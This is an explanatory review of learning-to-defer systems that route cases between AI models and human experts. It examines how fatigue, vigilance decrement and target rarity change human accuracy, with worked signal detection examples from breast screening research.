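# Fatigue, vigilance and changing human accuracy in systems that pass cases to people

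## How deferral systems use human accuracy, and why it may not be constant

Many organisations divide decisions between a computer model and a person. Hospital software may clear plainly normal chest X-rays and send the rest to a radiologist, and a social media company may delete obvious abuse automatically and leave doubtful posts to its moderators. Such systems perform algorithmic triage, meaning that a model decides which cases a person sees or in what order. To divide the work well, a designer needs to know how often the person is right, and most published methods treat that accuracy as a single fixed value.

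Human accuracy may not be constant. Psychologists have studied for more than seventy years whether people find fewer targets as a monitoring task continues, and medical researchers have asked similar questions about long shifts, lost sleep and heavy caseloads. Laboratory experiments often show a decline, but some of the largest studies of people at work show none. Whether a triage system should allow for changing human accuracy therefore depends on the kind of change, the job, and how well anyone can measure the change.

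### The deferral rule

The earliest models of this type abstained when they were uncertain. In this approach, called rejection learning, the model receives a constant penalty for every case it declines, regardless of who handles it afterwards. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) replaced that constant with the loss from that person's decision and named the result learning to defer. Its example is a melanoma detector that is poor at detecting non-pigmented melanomas. A model that abstains when uncertain would pass all such cases to the doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the model should answer despite its uncertainty.

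Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, gave the method the mathematical form that much later work builds on. Their system has a classifier, which answers cases, and a deferral rule (they call it the rejector), which picks who answers. The system errs when the classifier is wrong on a case it keeps or the expert is wrong on a case it passes on. Mozannar and Sontag proved that the following rule makes the fewest errors on average:

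defer case x when P(expert is right | x) ≥ P(AI is right | x)

The right-hand side is the probability of the most likely label, given everything the model can observe about x. If the model assigns an 85% probability to its reading of an X-ray, and the expert reads 90% of similar X-rays correctly, the system passes the case to the expert. The expert can be more accurate than even the best possible classifier, because the expert may have information the model lacks.

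In practice nobody knows these probabilities, so the system learns them from records that each contain a case, its true label and the expert's answer. For a task with K possible labels, the network has K + 1 outputs, and the extra one stands for deferral. Training raises the score of the true label on every record, and also raises the score of deferral when the expert was right. At the optimum, the scores are proportional to the underlying probabilities, so choosing the highest score gives the same decisions as the rule.

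Designers can also account for the expert's time by adding a penalty for each consultation. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) includes a version with this penalty. In the simplest case, the system then consults the expert only if the expert's chance of being right exceeds the AI's by at least the penalty. A higher penalty raises coverage, which is the share of cases the AI decides alone.

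The same paper defines the expert as "a fixed predictor", and Madras and colleagues call the human decision-maker "a fixed, unknown black-box". This assumption enters through the training records, which don't show when each decision was made. Suppose an expert is right 92% of the time when fresh and 78% when tired, and the records contain equal amounts of each. The system learns an accuracy of 85%, which may be correct only briefly, as the expert passes between fresh and tired.

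Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, write the rule for an expert who changes:

defer case x at time t when Pₜ(expert is right | x) ≥ P(AI is right | x)

Only the left-hand side has a t, because they assume the task and the classifier do not change. Here t is a position in a sequence, such as the fortieth image of a session. They note that a description of the expert's current state, for instance from bodily measurements, could replace t.

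### Seeing less well, or saying yes less often

These rules treat two kinds of error as the same, which is a serious defect when targets are rare. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) analysed English breast screening data in which about 1% of women had a cancer that screening found or that came to light within three years. A reader who cleared every woman would be right about 99 times in 100 but would find no cancers. Medicine therefore uses both sensitivity, the share of actual positives that the reader finds, and specificity, the share of actual negatives that the reader clears.

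Even these two leave something open. A reader whose sensitivity drops may have become worse at telling cancers from harmless shadows, or may just have become more reluctant to say yes. Signal detection theory separates the possibilities. It supposes that each case gives the reader some amount of evidence, that targets give more on average than non-targets but with overlap, and that the reader says yes when the evidence passes a threshold. Discriminability, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between them. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas:

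d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the hit rate, or sensitivity, and F is the false-alarm rate, or one minus specificity. The function z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. In their example, H is 0.9332 and F is 0.3085. Their z values are 1.5 and −0.5, which makes d′ 2.00 and c −0.50. The negative c means this reader leans towards yes; a higher c means fewer true positives and fewer false positives.

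The table shows two ways that reader's sensitivity could fall to 84% later in the session. It also gives the share of all cases the reader would get right if one case in a hundred were a target.

| Reader | Sensitivity | Specificity | d′ | c | All cases right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 93.3% | 69.1% | 2.00 | −0.50 | 69.4% |
| Later, says yes less often | 84.1% | 84.1% | 2.00 | 0.00 | 84.1% |
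| Later, sees less well | 84.1% | 50.0% | 1.00 | −0.50 | 50.3% |

The loss of sensitivity is identical in the two later rows, but only the last reader has lost any ability. The reader who only says yes less often misses more than twice as many targets as before, but the last column shows that this reader's overall accuracy has risen by almost fifteen points. A deferral rule that compares plain accuracy would therefore send this reader more cases. Mozannar and Sontag's general formulation lets a designer penalize a missed cancer more than a false alarm, but someone has to set those penalties.

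The distinction also affects the remedy. Factory inspectors often catch fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. Stanislaw and Todorov say this is usually because the inspectors' criterion changes, and that the remedies based on this finding would fail if the cause were poorer discrimination. The same caution applies to figures quoted in deferral research. Mou and colleagues cite a mammography workshop in which the specificity of 197 radiologists fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. The drop alone does not show whether the radiologists saw less well or had become readier to call a woman back.

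Both measures assume that the evidence follows two normal curves of equal width, which analysts cannot test from yes-or-no answers alone. Neither measure gives a finite value when a reader finds every target or raises no false alarms, because z is then infinite. Analysts handle this with small corrections, such as replacing a rate of 0 with 0.5 divided by the number of cases, but when a session contains only one or two targets, the correction may affect the result more than the reader's performance does.

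### Four causes of change

The term "fatigue" is too broad. Taylor-Phillips and Stinton (2019), in *Fatigue in radiology*, point out that much of the literature uses it interchangeably with sleepiness. A 2016 review, *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, discusses tired eyes, sleep deprivation and the tiring effect of prolonged decision-making as different problems. Triage requires distinguishing four causes.

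People's ability to detect signals can fall with time on task, meaning the minutes worked or cases read since the last break. Psychologists call this fall the vigilance decrement. In Mackworth's classic experiments, air force observers watching a clock-like display missed more signals after about half an hour. Breaks are the obvious remedy, and Taylor-Phillips and colleagues cite rules that require one every 10 to 15 minutes in cervical screening and every 20 to 30 minutes in airport baggage security. In their own study of more than a million women's mammograms, however, they found no such fall in cancer detection.

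A person can be short of sleep before spending any time on task. A reader may already be impaired at the first case of a night shift, because of hours awake or the body's daily rhythm, and a twenty-minute break does not make up for a night's sleep. Rotas and limits on shift length address this cause of fatigue.

Volume of work is the number of cases a person must handle in a shift or a day. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, mention a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after interpreting 162 cases in one day, compared with a typical load of 50. One example cannot show that the load caused the error, and people who handle more cases usually also work longer hours. If volume does reduce accuracy, a triage system can help directly by giving the person fewer cases.

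People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even if they are not tired. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. On one account that Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe, experts facing rare targets keep the same d′ but search each image for less time and raise their criterion. Rest would not change this, but a different mix of cases might. The triage system is part of the cause because it determines that mix. Taylor-Phillips and Stinton suggest that software that removed the straightforward normal scans would raise the share of abnormal ones and so raise sensitivity, though the harder caseload might also tire the reader more.

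A radiologist at the end of a busy night has usually experienced all four at once. Comparing accuracy at the start and end of that shift measures only their combined effect, which is little help to someone choosing between a longer break, a shorter shift and fewer scans.

### Clock-driven and count-driven change

A deferral system also has to account for whether its own choices affect the expert's accuracy. That accuracy may change with elapsed time or position in the session, regardless of who handles the cases (clock-driven change), or with the number of cases the human has personally handled (count-driven change). Mou and colleagues model clock-driven change in EDA-L2D, where the index t advances with every case, including those the AI answers. Zhang and colleagues model count-driven change in FALCON, where a workload counter goes up by one only when the human takes a case.

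The effect of lost sleep depends on time rather than the number of cases a person reads, at least within a shift, because having software read the next scan doesn't make the person less sleepy. The effect of volume depends on the number of cases almost by definition. The effect of time on task could depend on either. If the AI takes ten cases in a row, the person may be resting or may be watching a quiet screen, which is close to what Mackworth's observers were doing when they began to miss signals.

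With clock-driven change, a decision about one case doesn't affect the expert's accuracy on the next, so the time-dependent rule can compare the two probabilities one case at a time. Count-driven change requires planning, because each deferral lowers the expert's accuracy on later cases. It can be better to let the AI answer a case on which the expert is slightly more accurate, so that the expert is still fresh for a case that the AI is very likely to get wrong.

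### What a time-dependent rule could gain

Suppose an AI is right on 85% of cases, and an expert's accuracy falls in a straight line from 92% to 78% over a session of 100 equally hard cases. The expert's average is also 85%, so a static rule treats the two as equally accurate. Because the rule defers when the expert is at least as accurate as the AI, it sends every case to the expert, and coverage is zero. Sending every case to the AI, or tossing a coin for each one, would give the same 85% accuracy.

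The time-dependent rule defers to the expert while the expert's accuracy is above 85%, which is for the first 50 cases, so coverage is 50%. The expert averages 88.5% on those cases and the AI gets 85% of the rest right, so the system's accuracy is 86.75%. The gain of 1.75 points is one-eighth of the expert's 14-point fall in accuracy, and the gain would be one-eighth of any straight-line fall centred on the AI's accuracy. A 4-point fall, for example, would give a gain of half a point.

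The calculation assumes, first, that the expert's accuracy declines during the session. If it stays at 85% throughout, deferring the first half of the cases makes no difference to accuracy. If the expert warms up, improving from 78% to 92%, the same policy uses the expert when they are least accurate and scores 83.25%, which is lower than the expert or the model would score alone. If the expert holds steady at 88%, the policy scores 86.5%, whereas deferring every case would score 88%.

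The decline must also be known, though the exact crossing point matters less. Switching to the AI twenty cases too early or too late, at case 30 or case 70, still gives about 86.5% accuracy. Getting the direction of the trend wrong lowers accuracy far more.

The example also assumes that the change is clock-driven. If it were count-driven, with the expert losing the same amount of accuracy per case handled, the total would still be 86.75% whichever 50 cases the expert took, including every second case or the last 50. Under clock-driven change, the total returns to the original 85% if the expert takes every second case, and falls to 83.25% if the expert takes only the last 50. A system that assumes clock-driven change and one that assumes count-driven change could therefore both fit the same records of an expert who read every case, but recommend different schedules.

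The least realistic assumption in the example is that all cases are equally difficult. A static rule already benefits from differences between cases by sending each expert the ones that expert is good at, and any gain from timing is additional. The calculation also counts a missed target and a false alarm as equal errors, and it assumes that someone can keep checking the expert's accuracy. As Mou and colleagues observe, a system can learn whether the expert was correct only on the cases it defers. In this example it defers none after case 50, so if the expert recovered over lunch, the system could not detect this.

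## Mackworth's clock and laboratory studies of vigilance

During the Second World War, British aircrews over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for the small blips that indicated German submarines. They were well trained and motivated, yet they missed more blips the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate, and he built a simpler version of the task in his laboratory.

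The clock test, which Mackworth published in 1948, used a dial with no scale or reference points. A black pointer moved 0.3 inches around the edge once a second, and occasionally it moved 0.6 inches instead. The observer had to press a key on seeing one of these double jumps (See, 2014, *Vigilance*). There were 12 double jumps in every 20 minutes (Shalev, *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*). About one movement in a hundred was therefore a target, and a two-hour watch contained 72 targets.

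Detection fell by about 10 percent after the first half-hour and then more slowly for the rest of the two hours, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a US National Academies chapter. Mackworth also varied the conditions. Observers who rested for half an hour after their first half-hour recovered completely, Shalev reports. Another group watched the clock while waiting for a telephone message, which came after an hour and urged them to try harder. Waiting lowered their overall performance, but detection rose sharply after the message. Warning observers to expect more signals when an aircraft on a second display entered a "danger zone" made no difference.

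### When the decline is large

Later experiments usually found a decline too, but its size varied widely. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, combined 37 studies of simple visual signals. For stationary signals, such as a spot of light, the decline was small and essentially complete in about 35 minutes. It was larger for moving signals such as Mackworth's pointer, and Teichner assumed that tired eyes caused the difference. He harshly criticized the data because few experimenters had properly measured how well people could detect the signal before the watch began, and many averaged their results over 10 to 30 minutes, which hid the period when performance fell fastest.

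Detection depends heavily on the event rate, which is the number of items the display presents per minute, whether or not they are targets. Mackworth's clock had 60 events a minute. Detection also depends on whether observers have to remember what a normal item looks like. See describes an experiment by Lanzetta and colleagues in which people watched pairs of bars. In one version, one bar in a target pair was taller than usual, so observers could detect the target by comparing the two bars. In the other, both bars were taller, so observers had to compare them with a remembered standard. Detection held up until 48 events a minute in the first version but dropped at 24 in the second.

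See and colleagues looked for this pattern in a 1995 meta-analysis of 42 studies from 1980 to 1992, with 138 experimental conditions. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of the field's first 75 years, summarises their results. They measured the change in discriminability, which vigilance researchers usually call sensitivity. For each condition, they divided the fall between the first and last periods of the watch by a measure of random variation in the scores. The average result was 0.73 and the median 0.55, and the great majority of conditions showed a fall. These values cannot be converted into a percentage of missed targets, and they look larger than they would on the more usual scale because the divisor leaves out stable differences between people.

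Event rate influenced the decline differently depending on memory and the kind of material. When observers compared a physical property, such as brightness, with a remembered standard, the predicted effect rose from near zero at the slowest event rates to 1.0 at the fastest. When they compared symbols, such as letters or digits, with a remembered standard, it fell slightly as events came faster. In tasks that did not rely on memory, faster events worsened the decline for symbols but not for physical properties. The common summary that memory-based judgements suffer most at high event rates therefore holds only for judgements of physical properties.

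### Poorer discrimination, fewer yes answers or lapses

The meta-analysis contradicted earlier reviewers, who had concluded that observers mainly become more reluctant to respond. Swets, one of the developers of signal detection theory, wrote in 1977 that a stricter criterion almost always accounted for part of the fall in detections and often for all of it. The disagreement has lasted partly because observers in these experiments raise few false alarms. Thomson and colleagues argued in 2016 that this can make a stricter criterion look like a loss of discriminability.

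Suppose, for example, that an observer has a d′ of 4 throughout the watch, while c rises from 1.0 to 1.5. The hit rate falls from 84% to 69%. The true false-alarm rate also falls, from about 0.13% to 0.02%, but with only 200 non-targets in each period the observer will probably raise no false alarms in either. The usual correction replaces both zeros with 0.25%, and the formula then gives a d′ of 3.8 at the start and 3.3 at the end. The analyst would report a loss of discriminability even though d′ had not changed.

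To test the idea, Thomson and colleagues asked people to respond to the names of four-legged animals. Some people's lists included occasional lures, the names of creatures without four legs, which drew more false alarms. When they compared responses to targets and lures alone, they found a stricter criterion and no loss of discriminability. Fraulini and colleagues objected to the paper's theory and methods, and *The vigilance decrement* adds that Thomson and colleagues ignored large parts of the earlier literature. The point about false alarms is still sound, and it weakens any estimate of d′ from an experiment that produced very few false alarms.

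Someone who daydreams for ten seconds misses any target that appears and raises no false alarms. With the standard formulas, this looks like some mixture of lower d′ (poorer discrimination) and higher c (a stricter criterion). To separate lapses from these other changes, McCarley and Yamani (2021), in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, varied the strength of the signal and plotted how often people said yes at each strength, which gives an S-shaped curve. A stricter criterion moves the whole curve towards stronger signals, while poorer discrimination makes it less steep. Lapses of attention lower the top of the curve, because an inattentive person misses even the most obvious signal. Among 99 young adults, McCarley and Yamani found evidence of all three changes between the first and last blocks of the task.

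Later studies have given only weak support to the loss of discriminability. Gyles, Yamani and McCarley (2021), in *A hierarchical Bayesian analysis of psychometric curve changes in a vigilance task*, repeated the experiment online and compared the first and last four minutes. They found decisive evidence of more lapses and strong evidence of a stricter criterion, but only "anecdotal" evidence, a statistical term for very weak support, of poorer discrimination. Román-Caballero and colleagues (2022), in *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms*, reanalysed data from 553 people on a different task and also attributed the decline to criterion and lapses. Gyles and colleagues (2023), in *Psychometric curves reveal changes in bias, lapse rate, and guess rate*, also allowed for guesses, meaning yes answers unrelated to the display, and found that guessing, criterion and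 lapses all changed over the watch. What appears to be an earlier version of that paper, *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement*, includes "But Not Sensitivity" in its title.

The way a tiring observer's performance changes determines which cases are at risk. An observer who adopts a stricter criterion for reporting targets mainly misses faint or doubtful ones, while an observer whose attention lapses misses obvious ones too. A deferral rule that responded to fatigue by sending the observer only easy cases would therefore not prevent the misses caused by lapses.

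### Rival explanations

According to See, there are a dozen major theories of the vigilance decrement, and resource theory has the broadest support. Resource theory treats attention as a limited supply that continuous watching uses up faster than the brain can restore it. An older view attributes the decrement to underload, in which a monotonous task makes observers less alert or lets their minds wander. A third view is that observers could carry on but find the effort less and less worthwhile. These theories imply different ways to reduce the decrement.

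| Explanation | Breaks | Harder tasks | Motivation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depleted resources | Help, because rest restores the supply | Steeper decline | Helps little once the supply is low |
| Underload and mind-wandering | Any interruption helps, even without rest | Gentler decline, if the difficulty holds attention | Helps if it makes the task more engaging |
| Cost of effort | Help, because rest makes effort less unpleasant | Steeper decline, unless the reward also rises | Restores performance quickly |

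The experiment with the bars favours the depleted-resources theory, since performance dropped at a lower event rate when observers also had to use memory. But Mackworth's telephone call is hard for the theory to explain. Those observers had been watching for an hour without rest, and a few words of encouragement should not have restored their resources. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes another difficult result, from Adams and colleagues, who had people monitor between 6 and 36 sources at once, any of which could produce a signal. The observers missed some signals, but their performance declined little or not at all over several hours.

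The underload explanation fits the results from Adams's complex displays better. Grier and colleagues (2003) tested whether mindlessness causes the decline in detection. They compared an ordinary vigilance task with one designed to make responding automatic, in which people pressed a button for every ordinary item and withheld the press for rare targets. Detection declined in both tasks, and people rated them as equally demanding and stressful. These ratings suggest that a dull task can be hard work, which counts against the idea that observers fail because they have too little to do.

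Mind-wandering may still contribute to lapses in vigilance, since the difficulty may lie in keeping attention on something dull. Martínez-Pérez, Baxos and colleagues (2021), in *Propensity to intentional and unintentional mind-wandering differs in arousal and executive vigilance*, interpret their results with the resource-control model, a compromise in which control over attention weakens and more attention goes to unrelated thoughts. Mind-wandering is probably only part of the explanation, though. Robison and colleagues (2022), in *A multimodal analysis of sustained attention in younger and older adults*, found that older adults sustained their attention for longer than younger ones, and that the measured differences between the groups did not fully explain why.

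In an experiment by Hitchcock and colleagues that See describes, people watched a simulated air-traffic display for 40 minutes, looking for aircraft on course to collide. Those who received feedback detected more of these aircraft, and their performance declined less steeply. Other studies found that false feedback also improves performance, so the benefit probably comes from motivation rather than information. This only partly supports the cost-of-effort account, because performance still declined with feedback.

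Observers may also be learning how rare the targets are. Experimenters often give a short practice session with far more targets than the real watch contains, so observers start out expecting too many and report them too readily. As they adjust, they report fewer targets and miss more of the real ones, even if they are not tired. Craig analysed 30 published studies in 1978 and concluded that this adjustment was a major contributor to the stricter criterion. It cannot explain the whole decline, because Mackworth's observers recovered fully after half an hour's rest, which does not make targets more common.

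### Whether the experiments create the decline

The psychologist Peter Hancock, who traces the field's origins in *On The Nature Of Vigilance*, has argued that the vigilance decrement is partly iatrogenic, a medical term for harm that treatment causes. Experimenters place people in front of a tedious display that they did not choose and cannot alter, and forbid them to look away or do anything else. They then attribute the resulting failure to human attention, when the cause may be badly designed work. The misleading practice sessions, for example, could produce a decline by themselves. Teichner suspected another such effect, because he had often served as a subject in these experiments and found that his own motivation fell with each session.

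The best reply is that researchers began with a problem in the field and have since found signs of it in more realistic settings. See makes this case, though some of her examples are stronger than others. In one, researchers added simulated aircraft to the live air picture at NORAD, the North American air defence command. Operators showed no overall decline with time on task, but those on the midnight-to-7 a.m. shift did. See counts this study as support, but Taylor-Phillips and colleagues list it as finding no vigilance decrement. Since the decline appeared only at night, lack of sleep may explain it just as well as time on task.

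In a more persuasive study, thirty ships' officers kept four-hour watches in a realistic bridge simulator for eight days. On a separate vigilance test, they were slower and had more lapses at the end of each watch than at the beginning. In another study, 42 working security-camera operators watched 90 minutes of video from diamond-processing plants. About 23% lost concentration in the first half-hour and 60% in the second. Professionals evidently lose focus during long periods of monitoring, so the laboratory is unlikely to have created the whole effect. But neither study shows that they missed more real targets as time went on, and a deferral system needs data on those misses.

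### What professional reading lacks

In most vigilance experiments the signal disappears almost at once. Warm, Loeb and Alluisi found that people detected fewer than a quarter of signals lasting half a second, but nearly all of those lasting four seconds. A suspicious patch on a mammogram stays on the screen until the reader moves on, so the reader may still notice it after a brief lapse in attention.

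Readers also set their own pace. If they notice their attention drifting, they can slow down, look again or take a break, which Mackworth's subjects could not do while watching the pointer. Event rates in the 1995 meta-analysis ran from about 5 to 60 a minute, whereas the English breast screening readers, who showed no fall in cancer detection, took a median of 36 seconds over each woman's images, or fewer than two events a minute.

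Most laboratory observers are beginners who have done only one or two sessions. When Fisk and Schneider gave people several hundred practice trials, enough for detection to become automatic, their performance stayed stable throughout the watch. Radiologists have far more practice than that, but deciding whether a shadow is a tumour may never become automatic.

Volunteers also know that nobody will die if they miss a signal. Higher stakes may help professionals concentrate, but the radar crews over the Bay of Biscay still missed faint, brief signals on a display they could not slow down. A guard watching live camera feeds works under similar conditions, while a radiologist working through a queue of stored scans mostly does not.

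## Rare targets, and how AI triage changes how often readers meet them

Readers who expect to find nothing miss more targets, even when they can look for as long as they like. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs that roughly imitated an X-rayed bag. Observers missed 7% of the tools when half the displays contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Wolfe and colleagues proposed that after a long run of displays without a tool, observers gave up in less time than they normally needed to find one.

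Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), thought that many of these misses were slips of the hand. They had 20 people search for tools among toys, fruit, clothing and birds, and gave half of them a key for reversing their previous answer. People without the key missed 10% of targets at 50% prevalence, 19% at 10% and 31% at 2%. People with the key missed 4%, 10% and 10%, and the differences were not statistically significant. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that prevalence does not affect the error rate when people can correct themselves. But each group had only ten people, and the miss rate still rose from 4% to 10% in the group with the key, so the study is weak evidence of no effect. Researchers later found that the effect persisted with realistic X-ray images of luggage, even when observers could correct their answers.

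The objection still matters for medicine. Participants in Fleck and Mitroff's experiment viewed 1,400 displays and spent less than three seconds on each. Fleck and Mitroff point out that radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray, which makes a reflexive "no" much less likely. Researchers therefore needed to test separately whether radiologists show the prevalence effect.

### The same mammograms in a clinic and a laboratory

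Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 mammograms to the ordinary workload of a hospital's breast screening service over nine months. Half showed a cancer, and the rest came from women who had no sign of cancer for at least two more years. This raised prevalence only from about 0.3% to about 1%, and none of the 14 radiologists reported recognising an added mammogram. Nine months after this phase ended, six of the same radiologists each read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory, in about three hours.

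The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the laboratory. Of the 15 cancers they missed in the clinic, seven were found by all six readers in the laboratory, and the other eight were each found by at least one. The false positive rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, but this difference was not statistically significant.

Signal detection formulas give a criterion of −0.28 in the laboratory and 0.16 in the clinic, so the radiologists were more reluctant to say yes in the clinic, as expected. But d′, calculated from the same percentages, also fell, from 1.79 in the laboratory to 1.37 in the clinic. If only the criterion had changed, false positives in the clinic should have fallen to about 10%, which is 5 healthy women rather than the 10 observed. That difference may be chance, but something other than rarity may also have made the clinic readings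 worse.

Evans and colleagues acknowledge that their two settings differed in more than prevalence. In the laboratory, the radiologists knew they were in a study and that no patient depended on their answer. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made the radiologists try harder in the clinic, which would work against the result. They say a cleaner experiment is impractical because radiologists would notice at once if half their patients had cancer, and a laboratory version at 1% prevalence would require them to read thousands of normal mammograms.

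The 18-point difference may be larger than it would be for a typical set of cancers. Some of the cancers came from mammograms that a radiologist had cleared a year or two before screening found the disease, and such cancers may be especially easy to miss in ordinary practice.

An earlier study seems to contradict this one. In 2003, Gur and colleagues reported that prevalence had no significant effect on radiologists' accuracy. All the readings took place in a laboratory, and they measured accuracy by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the chance that a reader rates a randomly chosen diseased case as more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy one. If a reader becomes more cautious and lowers every rating by the same amount, the ranking of the cases and the area stay the same. The measure therefore reflects how well readers tell diseased cases from healthy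 ones, but not how suspicious a case must be before they call it diseased.

Gur's group reanalysed the data in 2008 and found that the readers' confidence ratings did change with prevalence, which Evans and colleagues describe as consistent with a shift in criterion. The two studies are therefore compatible, because radiologists may rank mammograms by suspicion equally well whether cancer is common or rare, and still call back a smaller share of the women who have cancer when it is rare.

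### A criterion and a stopping point

Wolfe and Van Wert's multiple-decision model explains how this could happen. *Avoiding potential pitfalls in visual search and eye-movement experiments*, a tutorial review, describes the model as a series of yes-or-no decisions. The searcher looks first at the item that most resembles the target and decides whether it is one. If the evidence meets a threshold called the criterion, the searcher answers yes and the search ends. If not, the searcher decides whether to continue. They move on to the next most promising item until the amount of searching reaches a second threshold, called the quitting threshold, and then answer no.

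Rarity affects both thresholds, so the reader demands more evidence before calling an item a target and stops sooner when nothing has turned up. Suppose that when targets are common, a reader looks at 95% of them before stopping and recognises 95% of those, finding about 90% of all targets. If rarity lowers the first figure to 80% and the second to 85%, the reader finds only 68%, even if their eyesight and knowledge are no worse.

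In this model, d′ measures how well the searcher can tell whether a single item is a target, and it can stay the same while both thresholds move. A d′ calculated from whole displays may still fall because, as in the vigilance experiments, false alarms that are already close to zero cannot fall enough to balance the lost hits.

The laboratory evidence mostly fits the model. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications between a condition in which 1% to 30% of displays had a target and one in which about half did. The criterion was 1.80 standard deviations stricter in the low-prevalence condition (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14), and it shifted more when the gap in prevalence was larger. There was no reliable change in d′ (difference 0.13, 95% confidence interval −0.11 to 0.37). Professional searchers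 did not differ reliably from novices.

The figure of 1.80 is probably too high. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, which often means that small studies with weak results went unpublished. Caruso and colleagues also had usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that met their criteria. Most of the low-prevalence conditions had a prevalence between 2% and 5%, and few were below 1%, the range found in cancer screening.

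The criterion shifted by almost one standard deviation more in experiments where people learned after every answer whether they were right. Repeatedly hearing that "no" was correct probably teaches people how rare the targets are. Caruso and colleagues describe a study by Lyu and colleagues in which people looked for blast cells, immature blood cells that can indicate cancer. When the cells were rare, both novices and experts became stricter if they received feedback, but neither group's criterion changed significantly without it. In some tasks where people classify ambiguous items one at a time without feedback, rarity has the opposite effect, and people begin to count doubtful items as targets.

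A radiologist rarely learns within seconds whether a decision was right, so the effect may be weaker in the clinic than in most laboratories. But it may persist without feedback. Fleck and Mitroff gave none, and their observers missed rare targets about as often as those of Wolfe and colleagues. The clinic readers in Boston knew from years of experience how rare cancer is, so they may not have needed feedback to learn it.

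### Bursts of common targets

If people miss rare targets because they expect none, one remedy is to change that expectation. Wolfe's group tried seven ways to help searchers, including making them answer more slowly and having two people search together. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only one of the seven helped people detect more rare targets. Searchers got a short burst of displays in which targets were common, with feedback on each answer, and then went back to the usual displays without feedback. They became more willing to report a target and stayed that way for some time, but they also raised more false alarms.

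Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, compared adding known targets in a single burst with scattering them through the work. Their 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls, and one real display in ten contained a T. Some students had 50 extra displays with feedback in the middle of the session, half of them containing a target. Others had 50 extra displays spread throughout, all with a target. Both methods raised detection on the real displays, and the researchers found no difference in how much they helped. Students also took longer to answer that no target was present, about 3.0 seconds instead of 2.8.

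In the second experiment, students searched for either a T or an O. When every extra target was a T, they became no better at finding an O, and extra Os did not help them find a T. In a third experiment, which used an eye tracker, known targets raised detection from 68.0% to 75.6%. The students looked earlier at items that resembled the target they had been shown most often, but they did not examine more items or become better at recognising a target they had looked at. The remedy therefore seems to work partly by directing the eyes, which the two thresholds do not account for.

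For breast screening, this means that planted cancers would have to cover the different forms that cancer takes, some of which are very rare. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, note that architectural distortion, in which breast tissue looks pulled out of shape, appears in fewer than 0.05% of mammograms. A programme that planted only obvious lumps might lead readers to look mainly for those.

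The number of planted cases needed is another obstacle. To raise prevalence from 0.8% to 10% in a session of 200 women, a screening service would have to add about 20 known cancers, which is 10% more work. Evans and colleagues spread 100 planted cases over nine months, deliberately keeping them far too rare to change what readers expected. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting known targets did not improve sensitivity over having two people check each case, though this does not rule out a benefit for a reader working alone. Airport security already mixes artificial threats into real baggage scans, mainly for training and monitoring.

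### What triage does to prevalence

A triage system changes prevalence by sorting real cases into groups. Suppose that 10,000 women attend screening and 80 have cancer. That rate of 0.8% is close to the 0.82% found by screening in the English data of Taylor-Phillips and colleagues. An AI clears 6,000 of the women, including 4 with cancer, and passes the remaining 4,000 to radiologists. Those 4,000 include 76 women with cancer, or 1.9%, which is more than double the original rate. Anyone who rechecks the cleared women finds cancer in at most 4 out of 6,000, or 0.07%, which is a twelfth of the original rate.

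Suppose also that before triage a radiologist had a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 96%, which gives a d′ of 2.79. Signal detection theory can predict what an ideal observer with this d′ would do if prevalence changed but the relative seriousness of a miss and a false alarm did not. The best criterion moves by the change in the natural logarithm of the odds against cancer, divided by d′. Those odds were 124 to 1 before triage, and are about 52 to 1 among the women passed to radiologists and 1,499 to 1 among the cleared women.

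| Group | Share with cancer | Criterion (c) | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All women, before triage | 0.8% | 0.36 | 85% | 96% |
| Women passed to radiologists | 1.9% | 0.04 | 91% | 92% |
| Women the AI cleared | 0.07% | 1.25 | 56% | 99.6% |

Real readers may adjust much less, or only after some time, so the table is an illustration, not a forecast. It shows that the same reader, with the same skill, could have quite different accuracy in the two groups. The extra sensitivity among the 4,000 women would find about five more cancers but also produce about 140 more false positives. This adjustment is why Taylor-Phillips and Stinton suggest that removing straightforward normal scans would raise sensitivity.

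Detection may fall a long way when targets are extremely rare. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, the Association for Psychological Science's account of research by Mitroff and Biggs, reports on a smartphone game in which players searched baggage for 78 kinds of illegal item. They found 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The comparison with the cleared women is imperfect, because each kind of item was rare in the game but illegal items as a whole were more common. Players may also have failed to recognise things they had hardly ever seen, and a qualified radiologist is less likely to have this problem.

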